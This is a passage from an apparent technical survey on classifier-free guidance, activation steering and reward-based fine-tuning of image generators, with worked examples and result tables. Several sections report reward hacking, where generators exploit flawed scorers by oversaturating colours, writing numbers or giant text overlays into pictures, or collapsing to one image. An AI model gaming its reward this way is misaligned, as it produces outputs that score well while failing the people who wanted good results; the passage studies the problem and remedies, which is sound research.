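Here z is the half-formed image, c is the label or prompt, and w is the guidance strength. The first term is the noise the network predicts when it has the prompt, scaled up. The second subtracts the noise it predicts without the prompt, which reflects what images look like in general. The formula can also be written as

guided prediction = ε(z, c) + w · (ε(z, c) − ε(z)).

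In this form, the program starts from the network's prediction with the prompt and moves it further away from the prediction without the prompt. If the network predicts noise of 0.6 for one pixel with the prompt and 0.5 without it, a strength of 4 gives 0.6 + 4 · 0.1 = 1.0. If the two predictions are the same, guidance does nothing, whereas a fixed steering vector would still be added.

Guidance approximately changes the probability of each image x as follows:

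guided probability of x ∝ p(x | c) · p(c | x)^w,

where p(c | x) is the probability that an image like x has the label c. Suppose a model asked for a malamute, a type of sled dog, is equally likely to produce a typical portrait or an unusual view from behind. A classifier would be 90% sure that the portrait shows a malamute, but only 60% sure about the view from behind. At w = 1, the portrait's share rises from 50% to 60%. At w = 4 it is 84%, and at w = 10 it is 98%. The proxy feature is how recognisable the subject is, and the unmeasured quality is variety. Softened best-of-n tilts the odds in the same way, with s in place of w and the logarithm of p(c | x) as the score.

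### Fidelity and diversity

Ho and Salimans tested strengths from 0 to 4 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and generated 50,000 images for each setting. They evaluated the images with the Inception score and Fréchet Inception distance (FID). The Inception score is high when a classifier labels each image with high confidence and the images cover many classes. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and it rises when images are poor or lack variety, so lower is better. The table gives results for images 64 and 128 pixels wide.

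| Guidance strength w | FID, 64 pixels | Inception score, 64 pixels | FID, 128 pixels | Inception score, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 2 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 4 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance improved both measures. FID was best at a guidance strength of 0.1 for the smaller images and 0.3 for the larger ones, then got steadily worse, while the Inception score was still rising at 4. As guidance increased, individual images became clearer but more alike. This matters to someone who needs a varied collection, but may not matter to someone who wants one good picture of a malamute. Ho and Salimans warned that reduced diversity could do harm where the training data already underrepresent some groups.

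The scales below follow the usual convention in later papers of giving the guidance scale as 1 + w, so a scale of 1 means no guidance. Text-to-image models often run at scales well above those that gave the best FID in 2022. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising the scale from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the variety of its images. At every scale tested, choosing the starting noise more carefully recovered some of this variety without weakening the guidance.

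### Oversaturation and its remedies

Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in their strongly guided images. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows how this damage develops in small pictures of cars, generated from the same starting noise at each guidance scale. Moderate guidance sharpened several of the cars. At a scale of 10, the colours were heavily saturated and fine detail was gone. At a scale of 20, patches of saturated colour hid much of the vehicle. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) notes a similar problem in video, where raising a single scale for the whole output can amplify attributes nobody requested. The researchers observed this as colour saturation.

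*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) explains oversaturation by splitting the guidance push into two parts. At any step, the program can estimate the finished image as a long list of numbers. One part of the push points in the same direction as this list and only scales its numbers up or down together. The other part is at right angles to the list and changes the content. The researchers measured the first part at 50% to 60% of the length of the whole push.

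Suppose the estimate is (10, 0) and the push is (0.6, 0.8). At a scale of 5, the program adds four times the push and gets (12.4, 3.2), which is 28% longer than the estimate. If the program first removes the part of the push that points along the estimate, it gets (10, 3.2). The change in content is the same, but the result is only 5% longer than the estimate.

The researchers tested this remedy with autoguidance, which replaces the prediction made without a prompt with one from a weaker model. When they used the whole push, their images became oversaturated above a scale of about 2. Removing the first part raised this limit to 2.5 or 3.

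They also applied guidance only within a certain range of noise levels and used the ordinary prediction for the remaining steps. According to *Guidance Matters* (2026), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed in 2024 that limiting guidance in this way gives better results. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, recommends varying the strength of guidance over time when guidance for one attribute disrupts others. Its other remedies include clipping extreme values in the estimated image and rescaling the guidance so that it cannot become too large.

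*Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (2026) traces some of the damage to the way programs generate images in a limited number of steps. In standard guidance, the correction at each step grows in direct proportion to the guidance strength. The paper proposes a correction that levels off instead and needs no extra computation. It gave a better FID than standard guidance in all nine settings of the main test, and a classifier recognised the requested class about as often. Switching guidance off for the final steps reduced recognition much more. However, standard guidance sometimes scored better on a second measure of image quality, and limiting guidance to an interval sometimes gave a better FID than the proposed correction.

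### Scorers that favour excessive guidance

Developers who use an automatic scorer to choose a guidance scale may set it too high. *Guidance Matters* reports that, for a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, the preference scorer HPS v2 gave 31.45 at a scale of 5.5, 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the image had begun to deteriorate. Over a set of prompts, all the scorers tested except PickScore and an aesthetic scorer gave higher scores as the scale rose from 5.5 to 20. Stronger guidance makes images match their prompts more closely, which many scorers reward. People's general liking for bright colours may also have influenced the scorers trained on human preferences.

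This bias can make a new guidance method look better than it is. The researchers measured how much of the correction from each of eight methods pointed in the same direction as ordinary guidance, and used this to calculate an equivalent guidance scale for each method. The new methods won much less often against ordinary guidance at that scale than at the usual one. The researchers had designed one of the eight themselves to show the problem. It raised preference scores under the usual test but did not produce better images in practice.

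The scorers can also undervalue a real remedy. A method called APG removes the part of the guidance that causes oversaturation, much like the correction in *Representation Conditioning for Generation*. *Guidance Matters* reports that APG eliminates oversaturation at large guidance scales, but it scored worse than standard guidance in the main tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have rejected it.

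### Comparing text and images

These studies use different models, steering strengths and measures, so they cannot show whether text or images tolerate steering better. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, October 2026) makes a closer comparison. It uses three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, that generate both text and images one token at a time from shared parameters, so it can apply activation steering to both in the same way.

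The steering targeted eight concepts, including emotion, age, cleanliness and colour. An AI judge compared each steered output with an unsteered one and picked which showed more of the concept. The concept rate is the share of comparisons in which it picked correctly. The judge also rated the fluency of the text and checked the images for visible damage. For each model and type of steering, the range of strengths ended just beyond the point where outputs broke down, so a strength of 0.5 is halfway to that endpoint.

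The concept rate for text peaked at about 0.4 of the range, where fluency was still about three quarters of its unsteered level. Beyond that point, fluency collapsed and the concept rate fell. Image coherence declined gradually over the whole range. At 0.6, it was still about 90% of its unsteered level, and the concept rate for images had reached more than 90% of its maximum. A developer can therefore overshoot slightly with an image and lose little, but the same mistake with text may ruin the output and weaken the concept.

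The comparison does not show that images can withstand stronger steering in absolute terms. In UniAR, where text and image activations have nearly the same length, the range for text extended to a strength of 100 and the range for images only to 10 or 15, depending on the vector. The two quality checks also differed, because the judge for images was told to ignore the usual smooth, synthetic look of AI pictures and report only visible breakage. An image could therefore have become blander or more conventional without lowering its score.

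### Steering while a feature is forming

Some language models generate text by a process similar to image diffusion, starting with entirely masked or scrambled text and working on all positions together over many steps. This lets a developer choose when to steer, as with guidance in an image model. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found that different features form at different times. In one small model, a text's topic was half developed within the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment took 23% of the steps to reach the same point. In another model, all the features they studied settled near the end.

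Steering at full strength throughout wastes effort on steps where the feature has not begun to form or has already settled. Zhou and colleagues present a simple model of the problem. If αₜ is the strength at step t, sₜ is how strongly the feature responds there, and cₜ is how easily quality suffers, then

total effect = Σ αₜ · sₜ and total damage = ½ · Σ cₜ · αₜ².

For a given effect, damage is lowest when the strength αₜ is proportional to sₜ / cₜ. For example, if generation has four stages, the feature's responses sₜ are 4, 1, 1 and 0, and each cₜ is 1, a constant strength of 1 gives an effect of 6 and damage of 2. Strengths of 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0 give the same effect with damage of 1. If the feature formed evenly over the four stages, varying the strength would not help.

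Nobody can observe sₜ and cₜ directly, so the researchers set the strength in each part of the process according to how much the feature normally grows there. They report that, across seven tasks and four models, this balanced control and quality better than constant steering or steering at full strength within a fixed interval. A given total amount of steering can therefore do less harm if it is applied at the right time, although the developer must still choose that amount.

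### Choosing a strength for each output

The same steering strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another, because one text may already be close to the desired style while another needs a large change. Diallo and colleagues found that comprehensibility depended on the prompt as well as the strength. An average over many prompts can hide both the texts that hardly changed and those that became incomprehensible.

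Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, adjust the strength separately for each text. Their system rewrites a passage in the style of a particular author, using a steering vector that combines several aspects of that author's style. It generates the passage at different strengths and rejects any version whose ending repeats the text just before it, or that reaches the length limit without being close to finishing. It gives each remaining version a score:

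score = strength · length of the output / (1 + collapse penalty).

The collapse penalty grows when the steered model's token probabilities move far from the original model's, and when they concentrate on a few tokens. Suppose three versions are each 100 tokens long. At a strength of 0.4 the penalty is 1, so the score is 0.4 · 100 / 2 = 20. At 0.6 the penalty is 3 and the score is 15. At 0.8 the ending repeats itself, and the program rejects that version whatever its score. The program keeps the version at 0.4.

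To save time, the program first finds a generally workable strength by repeatedly halving the range. It starts each passage at that strength and raises it in small steps until a version fails, then goes back to the last one that passed. If the first version fails, it lowers the strength until one passes. A short final search refines the result.

On a development set of Reddit posts, Tran and colleagues compared this search with fixed strengths. They automatically scored outputs for similarity to the author's style and to the original meaning. With a fixed strength, the style score peaked near 0.5, and the meaning score dropped sharply beyond that. The adaptive search matched the peak style score of 0.48 while keeping the meaning score at 0.69, a better combination than any fixed strength achieved.

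The method combines a hard rule with a softer trade-off. Rejection suits endless repetition, because a developer would never accept it in exchange for more style. But neither the rule nor the score checks whether the passage sounds like the author or keeps its meaning, so a fluent passage with a changed meaning could pass. The score also treats more strength as more style, which did not hold for joy at the highest strength in Diallo and colleagues' study. In a separate test, people preferred the full system's rewrites to those of a trained rival in 114 of 185 comparisons that were not ties. This supports the system as a whole but does not show how much the adaptive strength contributed.

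## Images trained on aesthetic and prompt-matching scores

Steering leaves the image generator unchanged, but developers can also retrain it so that all its pictures score higher on an automatic measure. The usual measures are a score for beauty, a score that predicts which picture people would prefer, and a check that the picture contains what the user asked for in the prompt.

### What the scores measure

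Many of these scores build on CLIP, a model in which one part turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a piece of text. Treated as vectors, the two lists point in similar directions when the text describes the image.

The LAION aesthetic predictor uses only the list of numbers that represents the image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to predict a rating from 1 to 10. The weights come from 176,000 human ratings, in which the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. The predictor does not use the prompt, so showing the wrong animal does not lower an attractive picture's score.

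Preference scores take the prompt into account. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app where people typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one. They then adjusted CLIP so that its scores predicted the choices. The resulting PickScore is

score = T · (text numbers · image numbers),

where the dot between the two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, and T is a learned constant. Differences in PickScore predict users' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula.

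PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy on prompts kept out of training. Human judges, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, reached 68.0%. The aesthetic predictor reached 56.8%, the same as random guessing, which scores above 50% because ties earn partial credit. The human judges had to infer what a stranger wanted from the prompt, which helps explain why PickScore beat them. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favoured a better-looking image over one that followed the prompt more closely.

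The Human Preference Score (HPS) is another adjusted version of CLIP. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues trained it on 645,090 choices by paid annotators, whose preferences could reflect both how well an image matched the prompt and how attractive it was. These two qualities can conflict, and a single score does not show which one raised it. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated images for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them, which produced 136,892 compared pairs. All these scores also average over people with different tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the Pick-a-Pic data to fit separate preferences for 631 of the app's most active users.

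Object detectors such as Grounding DINO search an image for the things the prompt names, and the score depends on whether they find them, regardless of style or beauty. Some developers instead ask a language model that accepts images whether the picture matches the prompt.

### Early results

Black and colleagues applied their method, DDPO, to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator. DDPO treats each step of noise removal as a decision and raises the probability of the decisions that led to high-scoring images. Training on the aesthetic predictor's scores changed the model's pictures of animals from fairly natural images to artistic drawings.

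For prompt matching, Black and colleagues had a model describe each image and rewarded the generator when the description resembled the prompt. The images followed their prompts more closely, but nearly all became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not require this style. When the prompts specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The researchers had no general remedy for such failures. For the pictures they displayed, they checked saved versions of each model and chose the last one before the images deteriorated.

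Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a more direct method, DRaFT, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. It calculates how small changes to the generator's parameters would affect the finished image's score, then adjusts the parameters to raise that score. DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced almost the same high-scoring picture every time. Training on HPS v2 made images more colourful and less like photographs. A model trained on several scores together also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

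Clark and colleagues took the collapse as evidence of flaws in the score. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the collapse follows from maximising the average score, however good the score is. Suppose a scorer correctly gives three pictures of a fox 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8. A generator that produces all three equally often averages 6.9, while one that always produces the first averages 7.0. The objective doesn't reward variety, so a generator maximises its average by producing only the first picture. This explains why the pictures become alike, but they would become ugly or wrong only if the score were faulty.

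Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety by randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer's inputs during training, but the generator still collapsed. Adding a reward for differences between images made them more varied but also overly stylised.

DRaFT stores the changes made in training as a separate set of weights, so a developer can weaken their effect afterwards by multiplying them by a number between 0 (the original generator) and 1 (the fully trained one). When Clark and colleagues trained on HPS v2 and evaluated with PickScore, which was not used in training, scaling the weights down gave better results than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. PickScore is a useful check but not a very independent one, since both it and HPS v2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices.

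### Training on one score at a time

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of training the same generator on different scores. The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on HPS, on the Grounding DINO detector, on a prompt-checking language model called ORM, and on HPS and the detector together. They planned about 3,000 steps for each run and tracked a range of other scores during training.

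Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered object correctness and prompt match. The colours became very bright and often oversaturated. The measured values began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plotted only the steps before the collapse. Training on the detector or ORM improved prompt match but lowered the aesthetic and preference scores, as the generator moved towards plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. A detector can find a cow more easily in an empty field than in a crowded market, and a more detailed scene does not increase the reward.

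PickScore, another prompt-matching score and a combined measure of quality and prompt match did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. A developer who watched only the score being optimised would have seen steady progress, at least until the HPS run collapsed.

Malformed objects appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how reducing many human preferences to one number leaves a few surface features, such as high contrast, that optimisation then amplifies. Bright colour under HPS fits that description well. The malformed objects need a different explanation. No score is likely to reward a bent racket as such, but bent rackets can appear if the scores fail to penalise them.

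### Clean and flawed images

To test this, Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human judges had found visible faults in one and none in the other. A score got 1 point each time it was higher for the clean image and half a point for each tie.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
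| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did about as well as chance. The aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in more than half of the pairs, and guessing would produce a split that uneven only about once in 50 tries. The flawed images may also have differed in other ways, such as being more colourful.

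The detector and ORM had a different weakness, giving both images the same score about 70% of the time. When the detector's scores differed, it was right in 46 of 59 cases. A badly drawn handbag is still recognisable, so the detector counts it as found. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the detector gave both images 0.9. HPS scored the clean image 0.23 and the flawed one 0.29, and ORM scored them 0.60 and 1.0.

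ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own score. It asks an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic faults, and compares the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The researchers improved the wording of the question instead of retraining the model. A program collected the images that the model misjudged with the current wording, had a language model suggest why, and generated new wordings from those suggestions. It kept the best ones and repeated the process. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

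This required only about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to improve the question, so the figure for new images may be lower than 80%.

### Realism and beauty after training

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their training runs, and to an existing mixture of four scores called T2I-R1. They tested the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rated each image's realism, beauty and consistency with the prompt. The table shows the ratings for realism and beauty.

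| Reward used in training | Realism (1 billion) | Beauty (1 billion) | Realism (7 billion) | Beauty (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
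| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| T2I-R1 mixture + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The smaller model's results complicate the claim that training on these rewards damages images. Its realism and consistency with the prompt rose under every reward, even HPS. GPT-4o may have overlooked distorted objects, or the general improvement in the pictures may have outweighed them. The plots of the training runs show that ArtifactReward's score did not rise meaningfully under the ordinary rewards, so training did not remove the faults, but they do not show that training caused them.

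HPS training made the larger model's images more beautiful but reduced their realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly reduced consistency. Detector training reduced realism to 0.52. After HPS training, both models scored slightly lower on a second benchmark, which measures faithfulness. The contrast between the two models fits Neth's argument that optimisation is most dangerous when outputs already have valuable qualities that are not measured. The small model's images were so unrealistic at the start that almost any training could improve them.

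### Combining scores

When a developer trains a generator on HPS and a detector's score together, the generator gains less by exploiting either one. Filling the picture with bright colour may raise HPS, but it lowers the detector score if the detector can no longer find the objects, while leaving the background empty makes the objects easy to find but may lower HPS.

Hong and colleagues conclude that this helps only in part, because the images still looked saturated and the training mostly raised HPS. Their WISE results are more favourable. Training the larger model on HPS alone or the detector alone lowered realism, but training it on both raised realism slightly, to 0.57. Training on both also produced more beautiful images than HPS alone, and more consistent images than either alone.

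Combining the scores does little to correct errors they share, as with mixtures of translation metrics. HPS performed close to chance on the 202 pairs, the detector usually scored both images in a pair equally, and the malformed objects remained.

### Adding a score for the missing quality

ArtifactReward addresses the fault directly. In ten comparisons of models trained with and without it, adding it raised realism every time. Consistency with the prompt rose in nine comparisons and stayed level in the other. Beauty fell in seven, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, some of that drop may not make the images worse, since people might prefer the calmer pictures, but the study reports no human ratings of the trained models' images.

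The smaller model kept about 70% of the beauty it had gained from HPS training, while the larger one kept less than 30%. Even so, the larger model's images were both more realistic and more beautiful than before training. By these measures, adding the missing score worked better than combining the existing ones.

Optimising for ArtifactReward could also teach a generator to avoid whatever Qwen tends to mistake for a fault, such as unusual lighting. The score is based on the image without the user's prompt, so it cannot take into account whether someone asked for a glitchy photograph or a half-melted clock. The instruction to ignore deliberate styles may help, but the model has to infer what was deliberate from the image alone. A score for distorted objects also does not protect other, unmeasured qualities, such as variety.

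### A separate ceiling for each prompt

A good picture of a plain white mug may never score as highly as a good picture of a dragon over a burning city. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that ignoring such differences causes reward hacking. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed clearly between prompts. If training pushes every image towards the same high score, pictures of the mug soon reach the highest score that a good picture of it can get. After that, the generator can raise the score only by exploiting flaws in the scorer, for example with unnatural colours.

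They write the usual training loss as

loss = C − Σ wₖ · Rₖ,

where Rₖ is the image's score on measure k, wₖ is that measure's weight, and C is a constant meant to stand for the highest attainable total. Their proof blames C for being too high for some prompts. But a constant has no effect on which changes reduce the loss, so training with this formula is the same whatever C is. It always pushes the scores up. The real fault is that the formula never tells the generator to stop, and a ceiling for each prompt could supply the missing stopping point.

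Ba and colleagues estimate the ceilings before training. For each prompt, the untrained generator (Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo) produces 50 images. CLIP and ICT score them for prompt match, and HPS and HP score them for human preference. Ba and colleagues then discard every image for which another image scores at least as high on all four measures and higher on at least one. The remaining images form the Pareto frontier.

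Suppose there are only two scores, and three images get (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6). The second image beats the third on both scores, so the third is discarded. The first and second images each beat the other on one score, so both stay on the frontier. Selecting images this way avoids having to decide in advance how much prompt match is worth relative to beauty.

During training, the program pulls the scores of new images towards the frontier if they fall short of it. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. If two new images score (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), their squared distances to the frontier point (0.9, 0.5) are 0.08 and 0.16, and those to (0.7, 0.7) are 0.16 and 0.08. Matching the first image with (0.9, 0.5) and the second with (0.7, 0.7) gives a total of 0.16 instead of 0.32. An image that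 is already strong on one score can thus move towards a frontier point that is also strong on that score, and the pull ends once the image reaches the frontier.

The ceiling is an estimate of what the generator can do in 50 attempts without being trained on the scores, not of the best picture anyone could make. This makes it a cautious limit, since the generator can already reach it.

Ba and colleagues also remove scorers that start to damage the images. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares the current images with examples of the flaws each scorer tends to cause. At step 200 it detected oversaturation and vertical stripes typical of HPS, so the program removed HPS and went back to the version from step 100. At step 600 the program removed CLIP because textures had become pixelated. In a separate test on 200 samples, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

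From step 800, the program used only the ICT and HP scores and dropped the precomputed frontier. It instead pulled each image towards other new images for the same prompt that scored higher on both measures. Those images improve as the generator does, so the target rises too. The fixed ceiling therefore applies only to the first stage, and after that the method depends on the two remaining scorers being hard to exploit.

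### How much the ceilings contributed

The main automatic measure was the share of images that scored higher than the untrained generator's on both ICT and HP. This was 48% for the full method and 36% for the next best, which trained on HP alone. The shares that scored higher on all four measures were 17% and 14%. On CLIP, more than half of the full method's images scored lower than the untrained generator's.

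Most of this improvement cannot come from the ceilings alone. When Ba and colleagues kept the ceilings but replaced optimal transport with a simple weighted target, 29.8% of images improved on ICT and HP. Ordinary weighted sums of the four scores, with no ceilings, reached up to 29.5%. In another test, which used the precomputed frontiers, having GPT-4o remove bad scorers raised the share of images that improved on all four scores from 7% to 15%.

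None of the comparison methods trained on ICT and HP together from the start, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from leaving out the weaker scorers. ICT and HP come from earlier work by some of the same researchers. They predicted human choices with about 88% accuracy, against 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP, but one of the two datasets behind those figures also came from that earlier work.

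Human judgements are a better test because they do not depend on any of the scorers. Ten annotators compared pairs of images for prompt fidelity and visual appeal. The images were generated from 300 prompts in a collection written by real users. The table shows how often the annotators preferred the new method's images.

| Compared with | New method preferred |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 76% |
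| Training on HPS alone | 74% |
| Training on HP alone | 61% |
| Weighted sum of four scores | 80% |
| Blend of four separately trained models | 74% |
| Ceilings with a weighted target | 73% |
| Ceilings with a separate target for each score | 69% |

These results favour the method over every rival, but each percentage probably rests on 93 verdicts, fewer than the 300 prompts would suggest, because all the published percentages are multiples of 1/93 (76.34%, for instance, is 71 out of 93). If so, the 61% result against training on HP alone has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 71%.

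The annotators chose the new method over the weighted sum slightly more often than over the untrained generator. Training on all four scores at once may therefore not have made the images look any better to people, even though it raised some of the scores. Training on HP alone, with no ceilings and no second score to limit it, came closest to the new method. This suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from using a more accurate scorer.

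## Keeping an image model close to its starting point

A program can check lettering in a picture much more exactly than beauty. Text-recognition software reads the finished image, and the generator receives

reward = max(1 − edits / length, 0),

where length is the number of characters the prompt asked for, and edits is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would correct the text. A sign that should say "OPEN LATE" has nine characters, counting the space. If the generator paints "OPEN LATTE", the reward is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. Nothing else in the picture counts, so the words can be any size and the street behind them can be a blur. Wang and colleagues report that some models satisfy text rewards with "unnatural, gigantic text overlays".

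### Reinforcement learning for a flow model

A flow-matching model normally makes no random choices after the starting noise, so the same noise gives the same picture. But reinforcement learning needs variations to compare, and a probability for each. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a little fresh noise at every step and adjusts the velocity so that, in theory, the half-formed images keep the same overall distribution. Each step then draws the next image from a bell curve centred on the model's prediction, which gives the step a probability.

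The rest follows the GRPO algorithm used for text, with groups of images in place of groups of answers, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 and, during training, took 10 steps per image instead of 40. The images were rougher, but comparing them still gave a useful signal, and training ran more than four times faster.

A KL penalty is easy to compute here. The trained model and the reference model draw from bell curves of equal width, so the divergence depends only on how far apart the centres are:

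KL at one step = k · ‖v − v_ref‖²,

where v and v_ref are the two models' velocities, the double bars mean adding up the squared differences, and k depends on the step and the amount of added noise.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a standard result to show what such a penalty does. If training reaches the ideal solution with a penalty of weight λ, then for any two images,

odds after training = odds before · exp((reward 1 − reward 2) / λ).

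Suppose the original model paints a natural shop sign 100 times as often as a giant overlay, and the text reader gives the sign 0.9 and the overlay 1.0. With λ = 0.04, the overlay becomes 12 times as likely relative to the sign, which is still about 8 times as common. With λ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and the overlay ends up 220 times as common as the sign. (GRPO rescales rewards, so these weights are not comparable with those in the experiments.)

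### Training with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow-matching model, on 20,000 prompts for signs with specified words. They measured text accuracy on new sign prompts and image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of general prompts. One measure of quality was DeQA, a model that gives higher scores to images with less distortion and texture damage.

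| Measure | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.39 | 5.13 | 5.32 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.79 | 22.44 |

The penalty lowered text accuracy by one point and prevented most of the damage to quality. The result was similar for GenEval, a test that uses object detection to check the number, colour and position of objects. Accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with or without the penalty, but the DeQA quality score fell to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it.

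When PickScore was the reward, leaving out the penalty did not lower the quality scores, perhaps because they overlap with PickScore, but it did reduce diversity. The pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave almost identical results. With the penalty, the model kept its variety and its PickScore was nearly as high, at 23.31 compared with 23.41 without the penalty.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments with text, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. Here it did more, because the penalised model took longer but eventually reached the same reward with its image quality intact. This may be because the text reward can't rise any further once the words are right, so a slower model can catch up with an unpenalised one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking. They judged quality by automatic scores, so people might have noticed damage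 that the scores missed.

### Preference pairs and manifold drift

Developers can also train on a fixed set of preferred and rejected pictures. FlowDPO, which adapts direct preference optimisation to flow models, adds noise to both pictures and measures the model's error in predicting the velocity for each. Its loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(β · (Δw − Δl))),

where Δw and Δl are the changes in error on the winner and the loser since the reference model, and a larger β keeps the model closer to that reference.

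Suppose the reference model has an error of 1.0 on both pictures. One trained model has errors of 0.9 on the winner and 1.3 on the loser, and another has 1.1 and 1.5. The difference Δw − Δl is −0.4 for both, so they have the same loss, although the second model is worse than the reference on both pictures.

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) blame this subtraction for much of the damage. They picture realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Good training moves outputs along the surface, for example from misspelt signs to correct ones. But raising the error on the loser gives the model something to avoid without a realistic picture to aim for, which can push outputs off the surface.

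Under their theorem, a training update that starts to move an image at right angles to the surface will take the image off the surface if the step is small enough. The theorem applies to every loss and does not prove that FlowDPO's updates move images this way, so the case against FlowDPO depends on experiments.

The proposed remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term for the winner's own error. The version used in the experiments has the loss

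loss = τ · log(1 + exp((Δw − Δl) / τ) + exp(a · winner's error / τ)),

where τ is an adjustable temperature and a rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished image. With τ = 1 and a = 1, the two models in the example have losses of 1.42 and 1.54, so training now favours the one that got better at the winner.

Han and colleagues first tried this on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions and a dip as the rejected one. They counted a point as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value.

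| Training | In a preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with a KL term | 51.7% | 87.4% |
| Winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

With β = 1, FlowDPO moved nearly all its points to the correct horizontal position but none to the correct height. The KL term kept most points on the surface but also kept many away from the bumps. Training only on winners avoided this trade-off.

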